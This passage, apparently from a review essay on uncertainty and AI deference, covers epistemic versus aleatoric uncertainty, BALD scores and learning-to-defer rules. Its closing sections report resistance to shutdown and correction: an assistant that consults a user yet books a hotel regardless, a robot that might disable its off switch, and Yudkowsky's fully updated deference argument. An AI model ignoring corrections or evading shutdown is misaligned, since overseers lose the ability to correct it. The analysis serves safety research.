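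The other camp counts uncertainty as aleatoric only if no model of any kind could remove it using the given features. On this view, model bias is epistemic, because a curve would remove the error. Hüllermeier and Waegeman take this side, and it seems the better choice for safety, because an engineer who has attributed the 0.089 to chance has no reason to try a curve.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman say modern neural networks are so flexible that this kind of error essentially disappears, which might make the dispute irrelevant. Gruber and colleagues reply that their claim assumes the learner has every relevant feature and measures it without error, which is often false.

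Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, add that bias can persist even if the model class contains the truth, because training sets are finite and engineers deliberately discourage networks from fitting every fluctuation in the data. They trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly with very little noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. On the left, the networks failed to learn the curve, and the ensemble overestimated aleatoric uncertainty while its epistemic estimate stayed low. A system that requests help when epistemic uncertainty is high would not have requested it there, even though its predictions were wrong and it could have learned more.

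*Can we trust our models?* (2026) accepts part of this criticism. It proves that if a model's epistemic estimates are calibrated, they can't include the bias, but argues that people can still trust such a model locally. Jiménez and colleagues judge a model by comparing each prediction with the true probability for that input, while *Can we trust our models?* averages over inputs that receive the same prediction. That average can be correct even if the model is badly wrong about some of those inputs.

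### When the system can ask a question

The label can also change during a conversation. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "What is the capital of Georgia?" The answer is Tbilisi if the user means the country and Atlanta if they mean the US state. If half of users mean each, a chatbot that has to answer at once faces 1 bit of uncertainty, which more training can't reduce because only the user knows which Georgia they mean. If the chatbot can ask, one short reply removes that uncertainty.

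Kirchhof and colleagues give two readings of such cases. On the first, the uncertainty is aleatoric because nothing can settle the answer given only the conversation so far, and a follow-up question merely replaces that input with a different, easier one. On the second, the chatbot can already anticipate asking that question, so one could just as well call the uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic.

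Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had faced the same problem in engineering. Kirchhof and colleagues adopt their idea that the uncertainty is epistemic until the agent decides to stop asking questions, and aleatory afterwards. If the agent later thinks of another question, the uncertainty becomes epistemic again. Uncertainty that looked reducible can also turn out not to be. For example, a user who copied the Georgia question from a quiz sheet may not know which Georgia it refers to.

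This matters for the proposal because Lee and colleagues, like many others, call ambiguity in a question aleatoric and use "epistemic" only for gaps in the model's knowledge. A chatbot that used their labels and asked for clarification only when epistemic uncertainty was high would guess which Georgia the user meant, even though asking would take almost no effort. Such questions are common; Kirchhof and colleagues cite an estimate that 56 percent of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, are ambiguous.

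### Nine ways to draw the line

Kirchhof and co-authors also collected nine approaches to the distinction in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 post on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR. Seven of the approaches define the terms, and the table applies those seven to the four models from earlier that have never seen any Swahili and all give "kichwa" a 50 percent chance of meaning "head".

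| Definition | Result for the four models |
|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty is how many models fit the data | High, since models with either translation fit equally well |
| Epistemic uncertainty is how much the plausible models disagree | Zero, judging by these four |
| Epistemic uncertainty is distance from the training data | High |
| Epistemic uncertainty is total uncertainty minus the aleatoric estimate | Depends on the aleatoric estimate |
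| Aleatoric uncertainty is what the best model in the class would have left with unlimited data | Zero aleatoric, if the extra data include Swahili |
| Aleatoric uncertainty is the true variance of the outcome for that input | Zero aleatoric, since the word has one meaning here |
| The terms are labels for what practitioners intend to reduce | Epistemic, if the team plans to add Swahili |

The other two approaches do not use the split. One looks for the specific sources of uncertainty, and the other designs a separate measure for each task. Definitions can also conflict. A learner that has narrowed its options to two opposite models has the most epistemic uncertainty possible under some definitions and almost none under others.

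The field is less confused than the table suggests. Measuring disagreement and measuring distance from the training data are two ways of detecting a lack of knowledge, and flaws in either method don't show that the lack of knowledge isn't real. The disputes about model bias and follow-up questions are more fundamental, because the two sides can agree on all the facts and still use different labels.

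The blog post asks researchers to say which definition they are using and for what purpose, rather than to give up the terms. The position paper by Kirchhof and colleagues goes further and argues that the split doesn't suit language-model agents, which need to handle incomplete requests, choose good follow-up questions and explain their remaining doubts in words. They still find the terms useful in training, particularly for choosing which examples to learn from next. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for methods designed for interactive agents, since most research still deals with single questions and answers. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes starting from the decision the system has to make.

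### Relative to a frame, but definite within it

Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that neither kind of uncertainty is absolute. They argue that the split depends on a setting $(\mathcal{X},\mathcal{Y},\mathcal{H},P)$, which consists of the features the learner observes, the possible outcomes, the class of models it can use, and the source of the data. Changing the setting may turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty or the reverse, but within a fixed setting there is a right answer about how the uncertainty divides. Similarly, speed is meaningful even though a passenger can be sitting still relative to a train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground.

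The reply is convincing but limited. Anyone who accepts that the learner draws an unmarked coin for each toss has to agree that its uncertainty about the kind of coin is aleatoric. The reply also settles the case of the straight line. For Hüllermeier and Waegeman, aleatoric uncertainty is whatever remains when the learner knows the true probabilities $p(y\mid x)$, which don't depend on the model class. The model class only divides the epistemic part into error from models that are too simple and error from too little data, so all 0.089 is epistemic.

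Many engineers also think the two kinds differ in more than name. Li and colleagues hold that the two kinds have different sources and fundamentally different meanings. Their example is the wind load on a building. Engineers use past records to estimate how the wind varies, so their model of that randomness is itself uncertain. Longer records would improve the model, but the wind would vary just as much.

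However, this definition counts some uncertainty as epistemic even though no feasible learner could reduce it. With the cryptographic generator, for example, enough earlier bits determine the next one, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic given those bits as features. A system with a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would ask a person about every bit, and the person wouldn't know either.

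The setting also has to stay fixed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman say it may be impossible to assess the uncertainty at all if, for example, someone might swap the coin between tosses or a new outcome suddenly becomes possible in a game. An agent that works with strangers on the open internet will often be in that position.

### If the world is deterministic

A determinist might say that every uncertainty is epistemic, since perfect measurements would make a die roll as predictable as the earlier coin toss. Quantum mechanics may involve real chance, but physicists disagree about how to interpret it, and some interpretations are fully deterministic.

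Practical work can proceed without settling whether the world is deterministic. Gruber and colleagues note that determinists and their opponents agree that in most applications nobody can predict the outcome without error from the data at hand, and that it is useful to treat the outcome as random. Nobody at a gaming table has perfect measurements of the die, and a person whom an AI system asked for help wouldn't have them either.

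### Who fixes the frame

Determinism is therefore not much of a threat to the proposal. The more serious problem with a split that depends on the modeller is that whoever chooses the frame also decides when the system asks. Without changing the threshold for asking, a company that wants its chatbot to interrupt less can classify ambiguous requests as aleatoric, and one that wants to save money can use a simpler model. With the simpler model, as with the straight lines, estimated epistemic uncertainty may fall as the errors grow.

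Taken literally, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's version is even worse for an agent that decides for itself when to stop asking. The agent's uncertainty is epistemic as long as the agent intends to reduce it. Telling the agent to ask when its uncertainty is epistemic then amounts to telling it to ask when it intends to ask, which doesn't constrain it. The rule constrains the agent only if people set the frame from outside, as the designers of the Golden Handcuffs agent do when they choose its prior and the size of the imaginary punishment.

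Research on nuclear reactor safety suggests that the choice of frame can matter in practice. A 2012 report from PNNL, a US government laboratory, examined a method for judging the safety margins of ageing reactors. The method's physical model and almost all of its inputs are deterministic, so the analysts had to judge which uncertainties to call aleatory. The report notes a common view that such ambiguity is harmless if it doesn't affect the insights that matter for decisions. The follow-up paper, *Robustness of Decision Insights Under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (2013), found that those insights were unlikely to be robust to a change of labels.

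An AI system that uses such labels to decide when to ask for help probably has the same weakness. An auditor who knows only the system's threshold can't tell when it will ask. They would also need to know what the system can observe, which models it can consider, and whether its designers count asking the user as a way to reduce uncertainty.

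## The view that reducible uncertainty should replace epistemic uncertainty

If the kind of uncertainty depends on what a system can observe, which models it can consider and what it could still find out, the definition could include those factors. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* does this by replacing the two labels with the question of how much a given supply of new data would reduce a given learner's uncertainty.

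Bickford Smith and colleagues complain that researchers use "epistemic" and "aleatoric" for at least four things: how uncertain a model is, how much of that uncertainty more data would remove, how well the model predicts, and how much the data themselves vary. "Epistemic", for example, can refer to uncertainty about a model's parameters or to the part of the uncertainty in its predictions that more data would remove. A model can have the first without the second. Suppose a model predicts the sum of two parameters, and the data show that the sum is 10. The parameters could be 3 and 7 or 4 and 6, and no amount of data will show which, but every pair that sums to 10 gives the same prediction.

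### Starting from a decision

Suppose someone must choose an action $a$ without knowing some fact $z$, and a loss $\ell(a,z)$ says how bad each combination would be. After $n$ observations their beliefs about $z$ are $p_n(z)$. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss under those beliefs, and the uncertainty is that lowest expected loss:

$$h[p_n]=\min_a\,\mathbb{E}_{p_n(z)}\big[\ell(a,z)\big].$$

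The idea goes back to work by the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1962. It yields the familiar measures as special cases. If the action is a guess at a number and the loss is the squared error, then for beliefs with mean $\mu$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-z)^2\big]=(a-\mu)^2+\mathrm{Var}(z).$$

The best guess is $\mu$, and the loss that remains is the variance.

If the action is to announce a probability for each outcome, a common choice is the log loss, $-\log_2 a(z)$, which is larger the less probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Its expected value is

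$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 a(z)\big]=H(p_n)+\mathrm{KL}(p_n\,\|\,a).$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the announced probabilities are from the forecaster's real beliefs. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two match. The forecaster therefore minimizes expected loss by announcing their real beliefs, and the loss that remains is the entropy. For a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, the uncertainty is 0.09 under squared error and 0.469 bits under log loss.

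Other decisions require other measures of uncertainty. Suppose an agent is clearing space on a server, where deleting a needed file costs \$100 and keeping a useless one costs \$1. If there is a 50 percent chance that somebody needs a file, the agent should keep it, at an expected loss of 50 cents. If the chance is 1 percent, keeping the file is still slightly better, at an expected loss of 99 cents. Entropy is higher for the first file, at 1 bit, than for the second, at 0.081 bits. An agent that used entropy to decide when to ask would ask about the first file, although an answer about the second is worth almost twice as much.

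### How much new data would help

The next step is to compare the uncertainty now with the uncertainty after $m$ more observations. New data can raise uncertainty as well as lower it, and the change depends on which data arrive. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* therefore fixes a policy $\pi$ for gathering data and averages over the data that the real world would produce under it. This gives the expected uncertainty reduction,

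$$\mathrm{EUR}(\pi,m)=h[p_n]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[h[p_{n+m}]\big].$$

Letting $m$ grow without limit splits the total in two:

$$\underbrace{h[p_n]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathrm{EUR}(\pi,\infty)}_{\text{reducible}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[h[p_\infty]\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

Anyone who uses this split has to specify a loss, a learner and a policy for gathering data. The learner can be any method that turns data into predictions, including a single neural network, whereas the entropy decomposition needs several models to compare.

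The definition handles the four models with no Swahili, to which the entropy decomposition assigned zero epistemic uncertainty. Their 1 bit of uncertainty about "kichwa" is entirely reducible under a policy of collecting Swahili text, and not reducible at all under a policy of collecting more English. The choice of policy stops mattering only if the learner has a correct model and does exact Bayesian updating, and the policy samples densely from every kind of input.

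Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the usual definition fails without such a policy. In the example, all the training inputs are of one type, and their labels are fair coin flips. A hidden bit decides the label of a second type, which never appears in training. A learner asked to label the second type has 1 bit of uncertainty, and the standard formula counts all of it as epistemic because knowing the hidden bit would remove it. More training data of the first type would not reduce this uncertainty, though a single labeled example of the second type would remove it. The formula therefore can't measure epistemic uncertainty if epistemic uncertainty is the part that more training data removes.

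Two of Young's three proposed categories are uncertainty that more of the same data would remove and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove. The boundary between them is gradual. If the second type of case appears only rarely in training, the learner can still work out the hidden bit eventually, but the number of examples it needs is inversely proportional to how often that type appears.

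### What the standard formula estimates

Researchers who choose training data call the "epistemic" term in the entropy decomposition the BALD score, after the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that the score only estimates how much uncertainty more data will remove, sometimes badly, though many people read it as the amount itself.

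Take a learner that considers every bias of a coin from 0 to 1 equally likely. It predicts heads with a probability of one half, so its total uncertainty is 1 bit. The average entropy over all the possible biases $\eta$ is

$$\int_0^1 H(\eta)\,d\eta=\frac{1}{2\ln 2}\approx 0.721\text{ bits},$$

which leaves a BALD score of 0.279 bits. If the learner could toss the coin forever, it would find out the true bias, and its remaining uncertainty would be the entropy of that particular coin.

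| True chance of heads | Uncertainty after unlimited tosses (bits) | True reduction (bits) | BALD score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.279 |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.278 | 0.279 |
| 0.95 | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0.279 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.279 |

The score is about right for a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time and far off for the other three. With the earlier threshold of 0.3 bits, the system would never ask about a new coin, even one with two heads.

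Over many coins with evenly spread biases, though, the true reductions would average 0.279 bits. The proof assumes that unlimited data would single out one bias, so being unsure what those data will show amounts to being unsure of the bias. Each possible bias implies a long-run entropy, and the guess at this entropy with the smallest expected squared error is its average over the learner's beliefs. Subtracting that average from the total entropy gives the BALD score.

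It seems a little harsh to call such an estimate wrong, because before the first toss the learner has no evidence about which coin it has, so any score based on its beliefs would be the same for every coin. The danger is that designers treat 0.279 as a fact about the coin, or that the learner's starting beliefs don't fit the coins it is given. If every coin in circulation is fair, this learner will overestimate the reducible part of its uncertainty each time it starts on a new one.

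More data shrinks the error. The score falls to 0.058 bits after 5 heads in 10 tosses of a fair coin, and to 0.007 bits after 50 heads in 100, close to the true value of zero. In the simulations in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, the error also disappears as the number of fair-coin tosses given to a similar learner rises from 1 to 1,000. So the score is least reliable when the learner has little data, which is when a system that defers depends on it most.

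### Why BALD still picks good training data

BALD has a good record in active learning, which is puzzling if it is a poor estimate of the reduction in uncertainty that more data would bring. In the experiments in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, the model's total entropy tended to estimate the long-run reduction better than BALD did. We would then expect entropy to be the better way to pick training examples, but picking them by BALD produced better models.

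The paper's explanation is that BALD is better at estimating a short-run quantity, which is how much the next observation will reveal about the model's parameters. In the coin example, the entropy of the learner's beliefs about the bias falls by exactly 0.279 bits whether the first toss lands heads or tails, so the BALD score is exactly right about the first toss for every coin in the table, although it is wrong about the long run for most of them. In the paper's simulations, BALD was also closer to the one-step gain than to the long-run reduction, though the paper doesn't claim that this always holds. The short run is what matters in active learning, because labels are usually collected only a few at a time.

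Learning about parameters may still improve predictions only slightly. The toss that gives 0.279 bits of information about the coin's bias gives only 0.082 bits about the next toss, because the learner's predicted chance of heads moves from 50 percent to either 67 or 33 percent.

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, proved that this gap can be arbitrarily large. In one of their examples, the BALD score goes to infinity while the information about the predictions of interest goes to zero, because all the observations lie far from the inputs that matter. In a simulation with a pool of 100,000 unlabelled inputs, choosing by BALD gave much worse results than choosing at random, because the highest scores went to strange inputs at the extremes. Their alternative score counts only information about the labels of inputs that the model is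 likely to face. A chatbot that used BALD to decide what to ask people might similarly spend their time on unusual cases that no user will ever bring up.

### What nobody can calculate

Nobody has infinite data, so we normally can't calculate the reducible and irreducible parts of uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* acknowledges this and recommends emphasizing the split less in practice. It argues that it is more useful to estimate how much a limited number of new observations would reduce uncertainty.

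Even that estimate needs approximations. The new data aren't available yet, so the learner has to simulate them with its own model. Retraining on every simulated dataset often takes too much compute, so the learner may also have to replace retraining with an update that takes less. Both approximations are likely to get worse as the number of simulated observations grows.

The simulation fails badly for the four models with no Swahili. By the definition, a page of Swahili would remove their one bit of uncertainty. But if the models have to generate that page themselves, "kichwa" will mean "head" in about half of the sentences and "tail" in the others, as if a coin were flipped for each sentence. Nothing on the generated page favours one model over another, so the estimated reduction is zero. The new definition classifies the case correctly, but a system that relied on the estimate still wouldn't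 ask.

### When better predictions are less certain

Reducing uncertainty isn't quite the right goal, because more data can improve a learner's predictions while raising its uncertainty. Suppose the coin learner tosses a fair coin once and gets heads. It now gives heads a probability of two thirds, and its uncertainty is 0.918 bits. Unlimited tosses would move its forecast to one half and its uncertainty back up to 1 bit, so the true reduction is $-0.082$ bits. That makes more tosses look worthless, but they would lower its average log loss from 1.085 bits to 1 bit.

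Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, found the same effect in neural networks. A network trained on few examples was overconfident, and more data made it less certain and closer to the truth. They recommend tracking a model's uncertainty and its distance from the truth together.

They also argue that more computing power or a more flexible model can reduce uncertainty, just as more data can. In one experiment, networks with only one or two hidden units stayed more uncertain than they should have been, even with 20,000 examples. The excess uncertainty looked like noise, as it did with the straight lines fitted to a curve, but it disappeared in wider networks.

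Regret, which is how much worse a prediction does than the best possible one, is a better target. It is never negative, and for the learner that has seen one head it is 0.085 bits. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that for an exact Bayesian learner under log loss, the BALD score equals the expected regret under the learner's own posterior.

They also prove that the best score depends on how the system will use it. If the system abstains to keep its overall error low, it should rank cases by total uncertainty. If it abstains to limit only the avoidable part of the error, it should rank them by regret, and if it has to keep both within limits, by a weighted mix of the two. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires yet another score. They tested fourteen methods on data that several people had labelled, and some methods that ranked first on one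 task ranked last on another. Like *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, they conclude that researchers should first state what decision the score is for.

### Whether the old terms need replacing

Some researchers want to keep the old terms. Alamri and colleagues describe a 2026 defence by Sale and co-authors, who hold that the distinction is sound once people state their modelling setup, and that the critics have found faults only in particular formulas. Hüllermeier and Waegeman take much the same position. (The entropy decomposition does break several rules that theorists have proposed for such measures, but that is a fault in one formula.)

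The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both need the same list of choices before they can classify any uncertainty. The practical advantage of expected uncertainty reduction is that nobody can calculate it without writing that list down, whereas people can easily call an uncertainty "epistemic" without ever saying what would remove it.

### Reducible by whom, with what, and by when

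The policy for gathering data is the most important item on the list for a system that might defer, because asking a person is one such policy. The table shows how much each option would reduce the uncertainty of a chatbot that was trained only on English text and assigns equal probability to two answers.

| Uncertainty (1 bit each) | More English training text | Asking an English-speaking user | Swahili dictionary |
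|---|---|---|---|
| How a fair coin will land | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Which Georgia the user means | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| What "kichwa" means | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a designer defines reducible uncertainty as whatever more of the same training data would remove, no row in the table has any. The designer could instead just label the last two rows "reducible", but would still not know whether the chatbot should ask the user or open the dictionary.

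Whether the agent should ask also depends on cost and time. If the file's owner knows whether anybody needs the file, a reply saves the agent an expected 99 cents, so asking is worthwhile only if interrupting the owner costs less than that. If the disk will be full by midnight and the owner is asleep until morning, asking saves nothing, even though the uncertainty is still reducible.

A system that used the long-run figure to justify asking a single question would also overstate that question's value. The coin learner can expect to reduce its uncertainty about a future toss by 0.279 bits with unlimited practice tosses, by 0.223 bits with ten, and by 0.082 bits with one, which is less than a third as much as with unlimited tosses.

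A company can still manipulate the list, for instance by leaving out the option of asking the user, but an auditor who reads the list can see that it is missing.

No such list helps with a model that is confidently wrong. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* warns that uncertainty alone can't show whether to trust a model, and that people need to check its predictions against something outside it. A chatbot that is wrongly certain that "kichwa" means "tail" has no uncertainty to reduce, so it won't ask about the word, and the mistake will remain until someone who knows Swahili reads the translation.

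## The view that deference should depend on what the human knows

Even if a system knows that its uncertainty is reducible, the person it asks may not be able to reduce it. Some researchers therefore compare the expected outcomes of letting the system decide and letting a particular person decide, whatever the kind of uncertainty. The system should hand over the decision when the expected outcome is better with the person deciding, by enough to justify asking.

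### From refusing a case to choosing who decides

The simplest version has no person in it. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace it to Chow's work in 1970 on classifiers that may refuse to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and a refusal always costs $c$. If the classifier gives its favourite label a probability of $p$, answering costs $1-p$ on average, so it should refuse when

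$$1-p>c.$$

With $c=0.1$, the classifier answers only if its confidence is at least 90 percent. It abstains from calling a fair coin and from translating "kichwa", because $p$ is 0.5 for both.

A fixed cost is reasonable if nobody looks at the refused cases. If they go to an expert, though, the cost of refusing depends on how often the expert is wrong about cases like this one. Let $x$ be the input, $Y$ the right answer, $M$ the expert's answer and $c(x)$ the cost of asking. The system should defer when

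$$\underbrace{1-\max_y P(Y=y\mid x)}_{\text{system's chance of error}}>\underbrace{P(M\neq Y\mid x)}_{\text{expert's chance of error}}+\;c(x).$$

Mozannar and Sontag prove that this rule is optimal when there is no penalty for asking, and note that a penalty is easy to add. If the whole right-hand side is constant, the rule reduces to Chow's.

For the fair coin, the system and the expert each have a 50 percent chance of error, so the system should decide for itself if asking has any cost. For "kichwa", a Swahili speaker is almost never wrong, so the system should defer if the cost of asking is less than about 0.5. Under the rule, even a confident system should sometimes defer. If a classifier is right 90 percent of the time on some type of X-ray and a radiologist is right 99 percent of the time, the radiologist should read it unless the cost of asking is more than 0.09.

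The expert may also have information that the system can never get. A doctor can examine the patient, while the classifier has only the image. The classifier's uncertainty given that image might be entirely aleatoric, so more training images would not reduce it. It should still defer to the doctor, but a system that deferred only on epistemic uncertainty would classify the image itself.

To apply the rule, a system has to estimate how often the expert is right. Mozannar and Sontag train a neural network on past cases that record both the expert's decision and the right answer. The network has one output for each label and one for "defer". Training raises the probability of the right label in each case, and also the probability of "defer" if the expert got that case right. In the ideal limit, each label's output is its true probability divided by $1+a$, where $a$ is the expert's accuracy on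 such cases, and the "defer" output is $a/(1+a)$. If two labels have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the expert is right 80 percent of the time, the outputs are 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44. The system defers because the "defer" output is the largest.

Training the two parts together lets the classifier specialise. In a toy example by Mozannar and Sontag, the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the system can only separate classes with a straight line. A line fitted to both groups is likely to work for neither. The better system leaves the larger group to the expert and fits its line to the smaller one. It will be bad at the larger group's cases, but this does no harm as long as the expert is there. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) had already set up the problem in the same way, but according to Mozannar and Sontag, its method doesn't let the classifier adapt to the expert in this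 way. Later work has kept the basic comparison. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), for instance, allows one weight for the expert's mistakes and adds a fixed penalty for every query.

### The same beliefs and different people

Suppose an agent is considering an action that is worth $+10$ with probability 0.7 and $-20$ with probability 0.3. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent acts alone, it can expect

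$$0.7\times10-0.3\times20=1.$$

If the AI defers to a person who knows how the action will turn out, that person approves it in the good case and blocks it in the bad one, so deferring is worth $0.7\times10=7$. A person who knows only the same odds as the AI will always approve the action, because its expected value of 1 is better than the 0 from not acting, so deferring to them is worth 1.

Real people make mistakes and their time costs something. Let the cost of asking be 2, and suppose the person misjudges the action at rate $e$, whether it is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

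$$0.7\times10\,(1-e)-0.3\times20\,e-2=5-13e.$$

This is more than 1 only if $e$ is below $4/13$, or about 0.31.

| The person | Value of deferring, after the cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Knows how the action will turn out | 5 | Defer |
| Is wrong one time in five | 2.4 | Defer |
| Is wrong two times in five | −0.2 | Act alone |
| Knows only the odds | −1 | Act alone |

The agent has the same beliefs in every row, with an entropy of 0.88 bits, but the right choice varies. No score computed from those beliefs alone could give the right choice in all four rows, whether it measures total, epistemic or reducible uncertainty. The sleep specialists whose manual review was ineffective belong near the bottom of the table.

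The stakes also affect the limit on $e$. If the good outcome had a probability of 0.5, acting alone would be worth $-5$, and the agent should do nothing unless the person is good enough to be worth asking. If the good outcome had a probability of 0.9, acting alone would be worth 7, and even a perfect adviser would add only 2, which is the cost of asking.

### Obedience as a form of deference

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used the same reasoning to explain why a machine might let people switch it off. A robot aims to do whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can take an action worth $U$ to the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person, who unlike the robot knows $U$, can allow the action or switch the robot off.

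A rational person allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Waiting therefore never does worse than the robot's best choice on its own, and it improves on that choice by

$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\;\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}.$$

In the example above, $\Delta$ is 6, the smaller of 7 and 6. A robot that always acted would lose 6 on average from bad outcomes that the person would have blocked, so waiting is worth 6 more than acting. As long as the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, $\Delta$ is positive and the robot strictly prefers to leave its off switch working.

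Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then allowed the person to make mistakes. Let $\pi(U)$ be the chance that the person allows an action worth $U$. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from waiting becomes

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C),$$

where $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$ and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The slope measures how closely the person's decisions follow what is good for them. The robot's uncertainty, $\sigma^2$, counts only after multiplication by that slope. If the person's decisions have nothing to do with $U$, the slope is zero and the robot has no reason to wait, however uncertain it is. This is probably the clearest statement of the view in mathematical form.

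Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler would be a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem of getting a robot to wait for human correction by making it as unsure as possible. Exaggerated doubt makes a robot easier to correct but less useful, and they found that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

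### How good the person has to be

The 31 percent limit makes deference look robust, but it depends on the agent being fairly unsure. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through a more confident case. An AI assistant called Rob is thinking of booking a hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking's value to her is somewhere between $-10$ and 90, with every value equally likely, so booking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, deferring is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability $\epsilon$, deferring is worth

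$$0.9\times45\,(1-\epsilon)-0.1\times5\,\epsilon=40.5-41\epsilon,$$

which is less than 40 once $\epsilon$ passes about 1.2 percent. Asking is free in this example. Alice might mishear, lie or not know her own mind more than one time in a hundred, and Neth shows how to build a similar case for any error rate above zero by making Rob more confident.

Gathering information from Alice and deferring to her have different values here. If she is wrong 2 percent of the time, Rob loses nothing by listening to her and then deciding for itself, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. An assistant that consults people but always does what it had already planned has no working off switch.

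Rob could still be right to book. If Rob's beliefs are sensible and Alice is wrong 2 percent of the time, a "no" from her has only about a 16 percent chance of being a mistake. But obeying a mistaken "no" gives up a booking worth 45 on average, while ignoring a "no" that she meant loses only 5 on average. Neth objects that the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying a machine's goals perfectly, and now they have to get its starting beliefs right. He also questions whether future AI systems will always want to learn. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Agents that give extra weight to worst cases, which some designers might prefer for safety, can do better by their own standards if they avoid information.

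### When each side knows something

The comparison becomes harder when neither party knows everything the other does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The assistant can see whether the code is legacy or modern. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

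| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. The user's best policy is then to say no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to 1.75. The user then knows that any question is about modern code, and can block the crash, which has a payoff of -5.

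The user always has relevant knowledge that the assistant lacks, yet the assistant should ask only half the time. Garber and colleagues prove that the decision can safely go to one party whenever that party knows everything the other knows. When neither party does, giving the user more information can mean that the assistant should ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always ask a user who can see only the first digit of the version number. If the user can see the full number, the assistant should ask about only one of the two types of code, and the average result improves from 1 to 1.33.

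Much of this arises because the assistant and the user are limited in what they can tell each other. If the assistant could report the type of code along with its question, it could always leave the decision to the user without losing anything, and the average would rise to 2. So an AI system that asks for help should explain what it has seen, because how well the person decides depends on that information.

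### Fully updated deference

A person's knowledge is a reason to defer only while the agent can't get the same knowledge elsewhere at a smaller loss of utility. In the example with $+10$ and $-20$, suppose a test that reduces the payoff by 0.5 would reveal how the action will turn out. Testing and then deciding is worth 6.5, compared with 5 for deferring to a perfectly informed person, so the agent will run the test instead of asking.

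This is harmless, even desirable, if the agent is right about what counts as a good outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, argued that it is dangerous if the agent is wrong, and called this the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct it. But it would do better to learn all it can from them until it is no longer unsure, and then act on its conclusions. If it can foresee this, it also has a reason to avoid being switched off in the meantime.

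The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*. It illustrates the argument with an AI that is certain that people want paperclips but unsure which colour they want. People who try to switch it off can point out that they know the colour and it doesn't. The AI can then ask them for the colour, and once they answer, they have no other information that would give it a reason to defer.

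Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation that the person is the only source of information in their model. They said that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide what to do.

Russell answered that an AI could be certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given the truth a starting probability of zero. An AI that starts with broad, weak beliefs would converge on what people want, and until then it would act cautiously and ask permission. If its beliefs excluded the exact truth but included something 0.1 percent different, people would still do far better than they could unaided. He added that "keep observing" is an action people might object to, for instance if the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless the AI is sure they don't mind, it has a reason to ask before it continues observing.

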